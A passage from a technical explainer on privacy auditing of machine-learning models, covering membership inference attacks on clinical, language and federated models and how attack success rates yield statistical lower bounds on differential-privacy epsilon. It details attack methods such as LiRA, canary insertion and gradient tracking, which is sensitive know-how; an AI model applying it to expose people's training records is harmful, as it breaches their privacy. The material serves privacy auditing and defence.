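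Risk also varied between groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, records of Black patients were 31% more common among the most exposed. Records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were 126% more common, and those of cancer patients 18% more. In the mammography data, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed, even though the models were trained to predict breast density and were not given the findings.

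Small groups tended to be over-represented, probably because a model has fewer similar records to learn from, so it depends more on each one. But the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so other factors probably matter too. In the mammography data, differences in breast density probably distort the comparison by race.

Most of these measurements assume the attacker has the full record and good shadow models. Knolle and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts that an insurer could plausibly have, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

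Another test used RMIA, a newer likelihood-ratio attack that needs only one or two shadow models, against two publicly available chest X-ray models. The only shadow model was an existing public model, and the attack needed no specialised hardware. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may partly have detected differences between the hospitals' images. A real attacker might also benefit from such differences, but they make the AUCs a poor measure of how much the models reveal about individual records.

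### Pretrained language models

Membership inference works much less well on text used in a language model's pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of documents. For years it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the task was too hard, because few researchers could afford to train many language models as shadow models. Attacks without shadow models often did no better than guessing. Some studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared training documents with documents written after training ended, so their attacks could score well by telling old text from new.

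Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text, so the two groups did not differ systematically in date. After one pass through the training data, as is common for large models, LiRA with 128 shadow models reached AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70.

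Training on the same data more than once made the attack stronger. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass through the training data. The AUC was 0.74 when Hayes and colleagues trained the same design with two passes through half as much data, which kept the total amount of text processed the same. Documents that came late in training also tended to be more exposed than earlier ones.

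The attack's most confident guesses were also unreliable, which matters because an AUC is an average and can hide a few highly exposed documents. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Predictions for individual documents often flipped when Hayes and colleagues changed the order of the training data. They also found that a high membership score did not make a document easy to extract from the model.

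The models in this experiment are small by current standards, and the results don't show a simple trend for predicting the risk for a large commercial model. Larger models leaked more when the amount of data stayed fixed, but when the data grew in proportion to the model, risk rose at some sizes and fell at others.

### Fine-tuning, canaries and synthetic emails

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained language model by training it further on their own documents. This private dataset is much smaller and more sensitive than the pretraining data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how much fine-tuning can reveal. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on about 466,000 emails from Enron. They replaced some of the emails with copies of 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000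 of the same type for comparison.

Their attack doesn't need shadow models. It scores each canary by how much fine-tuning raised its probability:

score = log Pr(canary | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(canary | original model).

Subtracting the original model's value corrects for text that was already likely. If the inserted canaries score higher than the held-back ones, the difference must be due to either training on them or chance.

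An auditor also has to choose the text of the canaries. An ordinary email resembles so many others that it may leave little trace of its own in the model. A string of random tokens is distinctive, but it is too unlike ordinary language for some fine-tuning methods to memorise well. Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and found that it memorised random strings poorly.

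They therefore asked Gemma to write the canaries as realistic internal emails from a large US energy company around 2000, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. At 0.8, the results read like normal office emails. At 2.0, a typical email starts sensibly and then turns into nonsense, and at 3.0 almost all of the text is a jumble of different writing systems. Since the canaries contain no private data, auditors can read them and insert them many times without exposing anyone.

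Some companies plan to keep the fine-tuned model secret and release only synthetic text it generates. To audit this approach, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic emails, fine-tuned a second copy of Gemma on them, and scored the original canaries on this second model. Even if a canary never appears in the synthetic emails, it can slightly change the wording or topics of many of them, and training on all of them adds those changes together.

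The table shows how much the synthetic emails revealed. The middle columns give the share of inserted canaries that the attack caught at a 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would catch 1%. The last column gives μ, a measure of overall leakage (higher is worse), for ten copies.

| Canary type | Caught, 10 copies of each | Caught, 3 copies of each | μ, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.4% | not tested | 0.61 |
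| Real Enron emails | 12.3% | not tested | 1.45 |
| Start of a real email, completed by Gemma | 17.2% | 2.1% | 2.04 |
| Gemma, temperature 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.8% | 1.87 |
| Gemma, temperature 1.0 | 18.0% | 2.8% | 2.23 |
| Gemma, temperature 1.5 | 20.8% | 2.7% | 2.21 |
| Gemma, temperature 2.0 | 32.7% | 2.4% | 2.50 |
| Gemma, temperature 2.5 | 28.4% | 1.8% | 2.41 |
| Gemma, temperature 3.0 | 24.3% | 1.8% | 2.52 |

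An auditor who used random tokens would have found almost no leak in a system that revealed a third of the canaries at temperature 2.0. The method of attack mattered as much, since an older method that only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the synthetic emails caught less than 2% of every type of canary.

With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the leak nearly disappeared, and among the canaries Gemma generated, those from the highest temperatures became the hardest to detect. So no single temperature is best for every audit. In tests on a smaller Gemma with ten copies of each canary, the best temperature also rose with the number of weights LoRA could train.

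Withholding the fine-tuned model gave substantial protection. When Mitchell and colleagues attacked the 12B model directly, again with ten copies, they perfectly separated the inserted canaries from the held-back ones in a set that the smaller Gemma had written at temperature 2.0.

Canary design can also determine whether a system passes an audit. In another test on the smaller Gemma, Mitchell and colleagues used DP-SGD with a tiny amount of noise and inserted each canary only once. They considered an attack worrying if it could identify 75% of members at a 25% false positive rate. Only canaries that Gemma had written met this threshold, so an audit using any of the older types would have missed the problem.

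However, the canaries, at ten copies each, made up 6.4% of the training data, and high-temperature canaries made the synthetic emails less like real ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting canaries in the training run for the model that a company will release, so developers would probably have to use fewer of them and accept a less sensitive test.

These results are consistent with the weak attacks on pretrained models. Hayes and colleagues tested ordinary web pages, most of which appeared only once among millions in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues mostly tested text that they had repeated several times, and much of it was deliberately strange. Their figures are closer to the risk for someone whose unusual details recur throughout a company's emails than to the risk for a typical employee.

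### Following a record through federated training

In federated learning, an attacker can watch the model change over many rounds. *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* (Chang, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses these changes and needs no shadow models. After each round, the attacker measures the probability the model gives to a record's correct answer, then fits a straight line through these values. The model's confidence usually rises faster for records it was trained on, so a steep line suggests that the record was in the training data.

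The attack is fast enough for a participant to run on its own records during training, before deciding whether to send the next update. The participant already calculates most of the values the attack uses to monitor progress. In Chang and colleagues' test, the extra calculations took about half as long as the local training in each round. Attacks that calculate a separate gradient for every record took 373 times as long as the training.

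In tests with four participants where the server was the attacker, the method caught 54.4% of members on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 types of object, and 12.9% on CIFAR-10, both at a 1% false positive rate. The CIFAR-100 models were badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on training images and 34% on new ones, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a well-trained system.

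Any participant could run this attack, not just the server. Using only the shared model, which every participant sees, an attacker identified 15.2% of CIFAR-100 training records at a 0.1% false positive rate. A server that read the individual updates identified 12.8%. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, would therefore not stop this attack, though it would make it harder to tell which participant held the record.

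The attack on the shared model worked best when there were few participants and each held little data. When each participant held 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the attack identified 52% of members with 10 participants and 23% with 100, at a false positive rate of 2%. When 10 participants each held 10% of the data, it identified only 9%. Ten hospitals with a few hundred patients each would be close to the worst of these cases.

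## How does an attack's success test a stated privacy guarantee?

An auditor can use an attack's success rates to calculate a minimum value for ε, called the empirical epsilon. If that minimum is higher than the ε a developer claims, the claim is false. The calculation is simple, but the rates come from a limited number of training runs, so most of the effort goes into accounting for chance.

### From success rates to a lower bound

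A DP guarantee implies that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking the natural logarithm gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

Suppose the hospital claims ε = 1, and an attack on its training method has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 5%. The attacker is six times as likely to answer "member" when the patient's record is in the data as when it is not, and ln 6 is about 1.8. If these rates were exact, the true ε would be at least 1.8 and the hospital's claim would be false. Subtracting a δ of 0.0005 from the TPR barely changes this result, but it would halve a TPR of 0.1%.

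The guarantee also limits the answer "non-member". An attacker gives this answer at a rate of 1 − FPR when the record is absent, and at the false negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR, when it is present. The swapped inequality then gives

ε ≥ ln( (1 − FPR − δ) / FNR ).

In the hospital's example, the second formula supports only ε ≥ 0.3. It is more useful for attacks that are better at ruling people out than at confirming them. If an attack flags 99% of members and 60% of non-members, the first formula gives ε ≥ 0.5 and the second gives ε ≥ 3.7. The auditor calculates both bounds and keeps the larger.

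To test a stated privacy guarantee, the auditor picks one record, trains the model many times with it and many times without it, and counts how often the attacker answers "member" in each case. The resulting rates are shares of training runs, whereas most of the rates in the previous section were shares of people, because the attacker there guessed about many records in one model.

### Running the test

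Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, brought this kind of test to DP-SGD. In outline, the auditor does the following:

1. Choose two datasets that differ by one record.
2. Train the model many times on each, with fresh random noise and batches every time.
3. Give every trained model a score, such as how low its loss is on the record in question.
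4. Use some of the runs to choose a threshold score for answering "member", then set those runs aside.
5. Among the remaining runs, count the true positives and the false positives.
6. Calculate a lower confidence bound for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR.
7. Put these bounds into both formulas and keep the larger result.

Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on each dataset to choose the threshold and another 500 on each to count the errors. They made the record easy to detect by poisoning the data, which the definition of DP allows.

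The two datasets used in an audit have to differ in the way the guarantee specifies. Some guarantees cover adding or removing a record, and others cover replacing one record with another. Annamalai and colleagues point out that a replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so the two kinds of guarantee typically differ by a factor of two. If the hospital's ε = 1 covers adding or removing a patient, but its auditors swap one patient for another, a result of 1.4 would not refute the claim.

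### Allowing for chance

Auditors usually calculate the bounds in step 6 with the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution to find the range of true rates compatible with a count. Suppose the hospital's auditors train 1,000 models on each dataset and get 300 true positives and 50 false positives. The observed FPR is 5%, but the upper bound is 6.5%, because at any higher true rate the chance of getting 50 or fewer false positives would be less than 2.5%. By the same reasoning, the lower bound for the TPR is 27.2%.

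Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The resulting lower bound on ε is ln(0.272 / 0.065), or about 1.4, compared with 1.8 from the raw rates. This still refutes the hospital's claim of ε = 1, but it would not refute a claim of ε = 1.5, which the raw rates seemed to rule out. Both formulas use the same pair of bounds, so keeping the larger result doesn't reduce the confidence level.

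The correction is much larger when the counts are small. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with a proved ε of 4 and got a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2% with 1,000 trials. The raw ratio suggests an ε of 2.1. But the FPR was based on about two false positives, so the true rate could easily be several times higher, and the result supported only ε ≥ 0.31.

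### The number of runs caps the result

Even an attack that never makes a mistake can't support an unlimited ε. If it produces no false positives in 1,000 runs, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, and the same goes for the FNR. The best possible result at 95% confidence is therefore ln(0.9963 / 0.0037), or 5.6. For other numbers of runs, the calculation gives:

| Runs on each dataset | Largest ε that a perfect attack can support |
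|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold raises the cap by only about 2.3. To refute a claim of ε = 8 this way, an auditor would need around 11,000 runs on each dataset and an attack that never failed. If the hospital claimed ε = 8 but forgot to add any noise, it would still be certain to pass an audit with 1,000 runs per dataset.

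Running this many trials takes a lot of computing time, even for small models. Nasr and colleagues' experiments with their simplest attack took 3,000 hours of processor time, spread over 24 graphics processors.

Other randomness in training can also hide a leak. In one test, Jagielski and colleagues trained a small network to tell T-shirts from trousers, using gradient clipping but no noise, so it had no DP guarantee. When every run began from the same weights, the attack made no errors and gave a lower bound on epsilon of 4.54, the highest that 500 runs can support at 99% confidence. When each run began from different random weights, as is usual, the bound was 0.42. An auditor who saw only the 0.42 might have thought the model was very private. The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD does not rely on random starting weights, so auditors who want to test the proof can use the same weights in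 every run.

### Gaussian DP gets more from the same runs

The direct formula gives low results partly because it has to work for any algorithm. DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise, and an auditor who uses that fact can often show a much larger leak with the same models.

Gaussian DP states leakage as a single number, μ. It compares the attacker's task to telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are μ apart. If μ is 0, they are identical and the attacker can only guess. The best attack on such a pair satisfies

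μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the hospital's observed rates of 30% and 5%, these positions are −0.52 and −1.64, so μ is about 1.1. With the confidence bounds of 27.2% and 6.5% instead, the audit supports μ ≥ 0.90.

An algorithm with a given μ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for every ε, with

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At a δ of 0.00001, a μ of 0.90 corresponds to an ε of about 3.9. The direct formula gave an ε of 1.4 for the same 2,000 models.

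The difference arises because the leak is clearly visible only at very low false positive rates (FPRs). *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) considers an algorithm that adds normal noise and has a true ε of 1. At an FPR of 23%, the best possible attack has a true positive rate (TPR) of about 31%. The logarithm of the ratio of TPR to FPR is only 0.3, so the direct formula would greatly underestimate the leak, even after infinitely many runs. The ratio gets close to its limit only at an FPR of around 0.006%, where 1,000 runs would probably produce no false positives. With the Gaussian formula, the auditor can measure the attack at ordinary error rates and infer how it performs at very low ones. In one of the paper's tests, the direct method needed 100 million observations to get close to the true ε, while the Gaussian method needed about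 1,000.

That inference depends on the extra assumption that the algorithm's true and false positive rates follow the curve for two normal distributions. It can fail for randomised response, an old method for asking sensitive survey questions in which each person tells the truth with a fixed probability and lies otherwise. If that probability is 73%, the method satisfies ε = 1 exactly. An attacker who believes every answer has a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%, which the Gaussian formula converts to a μ of 1.2 and then to an ε of about 5.6. An auditor who relied on this figure would wrongly report that the algorithm violates its guarantee.

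The assumption matters for the conversion to ε, but not for testing a claim about μ itself. If the hospital's proof says that its algorithm has a μ of at most 0.5, a measured minimum of 0.90 contradicts the proof whatever the shape of the real curve. If the hospital claims only a certain ε and δ, the auditor needs to know the algorithm's curve before using this method.

For DP-SGD as a whole, the curve isn't exactly Gaussian, because each training step uses a random batch that may or may not include the record. Nasr and colleagues calculate the curve numerically, which works for the type of random sampling that the usual proof assumes. Many developers instead shuffle the data and go through it in order, and nobody knows the exact curve for this method. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) therefore uses the direct formula.

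### What changes as the attacker gains access

Nasr and colleagues (2021) measured how much each of the attacker's powers contributes. They tested six attackers against DP-SGD, most of them on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Purchase (online shopping records).

| What the attacker could see and change | Example of empirical ε | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|
| Final model's outputs; an ordinary record | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
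| Final model; a record designed to stand out | Higher than for an ordinary record | – |
| Every intermediate model; the same designed record | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Every intermediate model; a new record at each step | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Every intermediate model; a gradient of the attacker's choice | 0.3 | 1 |
| All of this, and the whole dataset | 3.6 | 4 |

The last attacker came close to the proved limit, so nobody can prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD without restricting the attacker or changing the algorithm. But the attack depended on an unrealistic training run. The attacker filled the dataset with records that the untrained model already labelled perfectly, so their gradients were zero, and set the step size to zero so that the noise never moved the weights. This left the inserted gradient as the only signal. Nasr and colleagues also repeated this attack a million times, compared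 with 1,000 for the others, so some of the jump in the last row may come from a more precise estimate.

The figures in the other rows are low either because models trained on real data leak much less than the proof allows or because the attacks were poor. Nasr and colleagues favoured the second explanation, at least for their simplest attacker, and their 2023 paper supports it for attackers who can insert gradients. Against CIFAR-10 models with a proved ε of 8, the earlier gradient-insertion attack had supported an ε below 1. The new method supported an ε of 5.8 with the same access and the same ordinary dataset.

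The new method uses evidence from single training steps instead of whole training runs. At each step, the auditor computes the noisy sum of gradients once with the inserted gradient and once without it, and measures how far each sum points in the direction of the inserted gradient. After rescaling, these measurements follow normal distributions, centred on 1 with the inserted gradient and 0 without it, because DP-SGD's own noise is normal. A run of 2,500 steps provides 2,500 observations of each kind, and the audit needs only two training runs. The auditor uses standard privacy accounting to combine the leakage from each step into a figure for the full training run.

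The results for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, calculated from Clopper-Pearson bounds, were:

| Proved ε | Direct formula | Using the algorithm's own curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 |

A Bayesian method starts from an assumption about the likely error rates and updates it with the counts. At ε = 8, it gave 7.09 instead of 5.80. It expresses uncertainty differently, and Nasr and colleagues warn that comparing the two results may be unfair.

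The researchers also planted faults in the training code to see which methods would detect them. In one test, the stated ε was 1.27, but the code added too little noise. The Gaussian method detected the fault when the true ε was 1.57, while the older methods still missed it at 2.17. In another test, the random number generator could produce only 100 different sets of noise, and the direct formula also missed that fault. Testing single steps can't find every fault. For example, if the code picks its batches in a biased way, the measurements at each step may look fine, and the accounting will combine them as if the sampling were correct.

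The figures fall again when the attacker has less access. An attacker who saw every intermediate model and could insert a record but not a gradient came close to the proved value for ε below 10 on one type of network, but did much worse on another. For an attacker who inserted a record at the start and saw only the final model, Nasr and colleagues' best result was about 1.6 at a proved ε of 8, after training 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without. The same attack detected no leakage on a dataset of random pixels and labels.

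The hospital releases only its final model, but a stronger attack could still raise the figure of 1.6, as happened with inserted gradients. Annamalai and De Cristofaro have since audited CIFAR-10 models through the final model alone, after choosing the worst possible starting weights and training only the last layer. A later recalculation of their results supported an ε of about 8.1, when the proved value was 10. Hiding the intermediate models therefore doesn't guarantee a large safety margin, though outsiders could rarely choose a hospital's starting weights.

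### Choosing the best result afterwards

Many auditors skip step 4 of the procedure, which is to choose the threshold on separate runs. They try every threshold on the final data and report the highest ε. This invalidates the confidence level, even though a real attacker would also want the best threshold. Each threshold's result can be too high by chance, and picking the highest of many results makes it more likely that the reported ε is too high.

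Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of choosing the best threshold after seeing an attack's results in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, using simulated attacks with a known μ. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting at a nominal confidence of 95%, so no more than 5% should have reported a minimum above the true μ. When μ was 2 and each audit had 1,000 observations with the record and 1,000 without, 8.9% of audits reported too high a minimum. With 10,000 of each, this rose to 19.4%, so a correct system could fail almost one audit in five.

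More data made the problem worse, probably because every observed score is a possible threshold, so each additional score adds another chance of a lucky result. With only 100 observations of each kind, the error rate was 1.8%, because the confidence bounds were wide enough to cover the bias.

Nasr and colleagues chose their thresholds this way in 2023 and acknowledged that the resulting bound is "technically not valid". They argued that the problem matters little for Gaussian DP, because every threshold gives the same μ. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this holds only with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the estimates vary around the true μ, and the auditor picks the highest one.

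To see how much published results depend on this, Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several audits and recalculated the bounds with valid methods. For the 2023 method, applied to a different CIFAR-10 network from the one in the table above, the averages over 16 repetitions were:

| Proved ε | Best threshold chosen afterwards | Best-performing valid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
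| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

Across all the audits that had chosen the best result afterwards, the valid bounds were between 5% and 93% lower than the originals. Some of this drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative, not because the originals were biased, and Dorseuil and colleagues still regard the original figures as informative estimates. But an auditor can't use them to claim with 95% confidence that a developer's privacy guarantee is false. At a proved ε of 8, the gap between the proved and measured values is 2.6 with the corrected figures, compared with 1.2 with the original method.

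The bias went unnoticed for years because most audits find much less leakage than the proof allows. An inflated lower bound of 0.5, for example, doesn't contradict a claim of ε = 1. But as attacks improve and results approach the claimed value, a small upward error can make a correct system appear to violate its guarantee.

The same thing happens if an auditor tries several attacks or several inserted records and reports the most successful. Suppose the hospital's auditors try 20 attacks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one attack will appear to refute a true claim.

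Auditors can avoid the bias by setting aside some runs, as Jagielski and colleagues did, but they then can't include those runs in the final count. They can also list a few thresholds in advance and divide the permitted 5% error among them (a Bonferroni correction), or use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a margin of error that holds at every threshold at once. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, this margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is too wide for an attack with an FPR of 1%.

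In the hospital example, 300 true positives and 50 false positives supported ε ≥ 1.4 because the auditors had fixed the threshold beforehand. If they had picked it from ten thresholds listed in advance, the same counts would support about 1.3. If they had picked it freely after seeing the scores, the inequality would support only about 1.02, barely enough to refute the hospital's claim of ε = 1.

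Dorseuil and colleagues suggest another method as a default, which splits the runs into five parts. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part and calculates a bound from the other four, using a fifth of the permitted error. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the highest bound. Applying this method to Jagielski and colleagues' audit raised the bounds by 16% to 40%, because it made better use of the runs. The auditor has to choose the method before looking at the scores, since picking the best of several valid results would bring the bias back.

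All of these methods are more cautious than necessary. In the simulations, even a threshold fixed in advance produced a minimum that was too high in fewer than 0.3% of audits, although the confidence level allowed 5%. The methods will therefore miss some real violations that a sharper method could have caught with the same runs.

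## Can an audit avoid retraining the model many times?

An auditor can get a valid lower bound on ε from a single training run by testing many records at once, instead of testing one record across many runs. This bound is usually lower than the one many runs would give, and some algorithms that provide no privacy can pass the audit.

This is worth accepting because retraining a model many times takes so much compute. The test in the last section needs hundreds or thousands of trained models. The hospital could train a small model that many times, but nobody will train a large language model a thousand times to check its privacy. The step-by-step audit of DP-SGD needs only two training runs, but the auditor has to see inside every training step.

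### One coin for each canary

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the repeated runs with many canaries in one run. With their method, the hospital's auditors would do the following:

1. Invent 1,000 patients as canaries, and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether to add it to the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by how much training lowered the model's loss on it.
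4. Guess "included" for the 50 highest scores and "left out" for the 50 lowest, and make no guess about the other 900.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Differential privacy limits how many guesses can be right. Before the attacker sees the model, the odds that a canary was included are even. If δ is zero (pure DP), seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. Odds of e^ε to 1 correspond to a probability of

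e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This is 73% at ε = 1, 98.2% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

Suppose the auditors get 90 of their 100 guesses right. If the hospital's claim of ε = 1 were true, they could expect at most 73 correct guesses, and the chance of getting 81 or more would be below 5%. They can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level, which they could not have done with 80 correct guesses. To find a lower bound on ε, they look for the success probability at which 90 or more correct guesses would happen 5% of the time. It is 83.6%, and ln(0.836 / 0.164) is about 1.6, so they can conclude from one trained model, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 1.6.

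Researchers had attacked many records in one model before, but they couldn't justify treating the guesses as independent trials, since errors in guesses about the same model may be correlated. The standard rule for changing several records at once doesn't help, because it multiplies ε by the number of records. Steinke and colleagues instead consider the coins one at a time. Even someone who has seen the model and knows all the earlier coins can guess the next one correctly with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). So the auditors are no more likely to get a high number of correct guesses than if they had made 100 independent guesses, each correct with that probability.

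The number of guesses still limits how high a lower bound on ε the audit can establish. If all of 100 guesses are correct, the audit supports only ε ≥ 3.5. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 9,000 guesses without a mistake. Those guesses could all come from one model, whereas the many-run test would need about 22,000 models.

### Why the bound comes out low

The calculation above left out δ, which matters much more here than in the many-run test. An (ε, δ) guarantee permits rare failures, and an algorithm could concentrate them in a few runs that each expose many canaries. The proof has to allow for this, so with 1,000 canaries and the hospital's δ of 0.0005, 90 correct guesses out of 100 support an ε of about 1.2 instead of 1.6. Steinke and colleagues call such algorithms "pathological" and don't expect real ones to behave this way, but they know of no general way to rule them out.

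The bound from an audit can be well below the true ε. In an idealised case with 100,000 canaries, where the algorithm releases a separate noisy number for each, the true ε is 4.38 at a δ of 0.00001. The best bound the researchers could get was about 2.7, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries in a dataset of 50,000 examples. The attacker could insert gradients and see every intermediate model. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit supported values of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. These figures are probably a little high, because they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result.

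The audit was weaker when the attacker could insert only images and see only the final model. Using few canaries gave too little evidence, but when there were many, the model apparently couldn't memorise them all. Adding ordinary training images weakened the audit further. This is a problem for the hospital, which also wants a useful model. About 500 invented patients would make up a fifth of its training data. In the CIFAR-10 test with inserted gradients, the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

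### Leaks that one run can miss

Better attacks can't close the whole gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe three algorithms that have no finite ε, yet can look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit:

- **Name and Shame** picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditors learn one coin for certain and nothing about the other 999. If they guess only that one, they will be right, but anyone has a 50% chance of getting one guess right.
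- **All or Nothing** publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, 99 out of 100 audits will find no leak.
- **XOR** takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last exactly. The attacker in a one-run audit doesn't know the other coins, so the output is useless for guessing any of them.

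XOR shows the effect of interference, in which the traces of different canaries mix. The definition of DP covers an attacker who knows every other record, but when a coin is tossed for every canary, the attacker no longer knows the other canaries. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit can approach the true ε only if the number of canaries with a privacy loss close to ε keeps growing as the auditor adds more. Algorithms that process each record separately, such as randomised response, meet this condition. DP-SGD adds gradients together, so interference is a concern.

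In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) analyse the same problem with information theory. They treat each coin as one bit of a message, training as a noisy channel, and the attacker as the receiver. DP sets a minimum error rate for the receiver. They prove that the attacker can't reach this minimum if the guess about one canary also depends on the other canaries' coins, so interference always makes the audit understate the leak.

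They conclude that one run is enough only if the algorithm draws separate noise for each canary and there are enough canaries to rule out luck. For example, if an algorithm adds noise to each of 1,000 sums, each of 1,000 canaries can affect a different sum. But if the hospital publishes a single noisy count of its patients, there is only one draw of noise, so adding canaries won't help and the auditors would have to run the count many times.

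An experiment by Keinan and colleagues suggests that Xiang and colleagues are too strict in recommending that auditors always avoid interference. Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and a proved ε of 2, using canaries whose gradients each changed only one weight. The average lower bound on ε rose from 0.49 with one canary per weight to 0.62 with eight, even though canaries that share a weight interfere with each other. The attacker guessed only the 100 clearest cases, and more canaries provide more clear cases to choose from. Xiang and colleagues' analysis assumes that the attacker guesses about every canary.

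Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the attacker the true result of each coin toss after it guesses. This gives back some of the knowledge that the coin tosses removed, and they prove that the resulting bound is still valid. In a test on a single step of DP-SGD, the bound kept rising as they added canaries, while the ordinary method's bound fell once there were more than five canaries per weight. They haven't tested it on a full training run.

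### Testing the whole curve

An auditor can get a higher bound from the same guesses by testing a more detailed claim. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses f-DP, which describes privacy with a curve giving the lowest false negative rate an attack can have at each false positive rate. Gaussian DP is one example. The auditor calculates how many correct guesses the claimed curve allows and rejects the claim if the attack gets more. A specific curve excludes many unusual algorithms that a single pair of ε and δ would allow, so the auditor has fewer possibilities to account for.

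Xiang and colleagues also use f-DP, and their bounds almost reach the true value for a list of sums with Gaussian noise. On DP-SGD, their bounds were higher than those from Steinke and colleagues' method but still below the proved values. They also audited a flawed variant of DP-SGD that adds far too little noise because it divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of afterwards. Their method detected the fault at every ε they tried, while Steinke and colleagues' method detected it only when the claimed ε was small. But their confidence calculation assumes that errors on different canaries are independent, so the canaries must not interfere with each other.

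Other researchers have improved the attack instead. Some canaries are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, and an auditor with one model can't correct for this by comparing runs. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) applies a method that estimates the scores to expect for each record if it was not in the training data. The method is meant for auditors who see only the final model.

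### Audits that leave training alone

A one-run audit still requires control over the training data, because the auditor must randomly choose which records to include before training starts. A regulator or hospital that begins an audit after training can't do this, but it can still compare how the model behaves on records known to be in the training data and records known not to be.

Members and non-members may differ in ways other than whether the model trained on them, which can mislead the audit. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares the coin-toss audit to a randomised medical trial and this kind of audit to an observational study. It gives the example of an algorithm that leaks nothing because it ignores its data and always produces the same output. If the known members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books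 published after 2023, a careless audit will still report a leak, because the attack can tell old text from new. Some tests of pretrained language models had this flaw.

The hospital could make the same mistake by comparing its training patients with patients admitted two years later. If its laboratory had changed equipment in between, the test results alone might reveal which group a patient belonged to. If an attacker guessed correctly 80% of the time for this reason, ε would appear to be about 1.4, since ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.39.

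The hospital can avoid the problem by setting aside a random group of patients before training. These patients then differ from the training group only by chance, and Cebere and colleagues note that the one-run analysis applies directly. Outsiders rarely have such a group for a large commercial model.

### Generated records and substitute labels

If real non-members are unavailable, an auditor can try to generate them. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model on some of the known training records and uses its output as non-members. Since generated records are never quite like real ones, it trains two classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. The baseline classifier uses only the record, while the attack also uses the audited model's response to it, such as its loss. *PANORAMIA* counts only the attack's advantage over the baseline as leakage.

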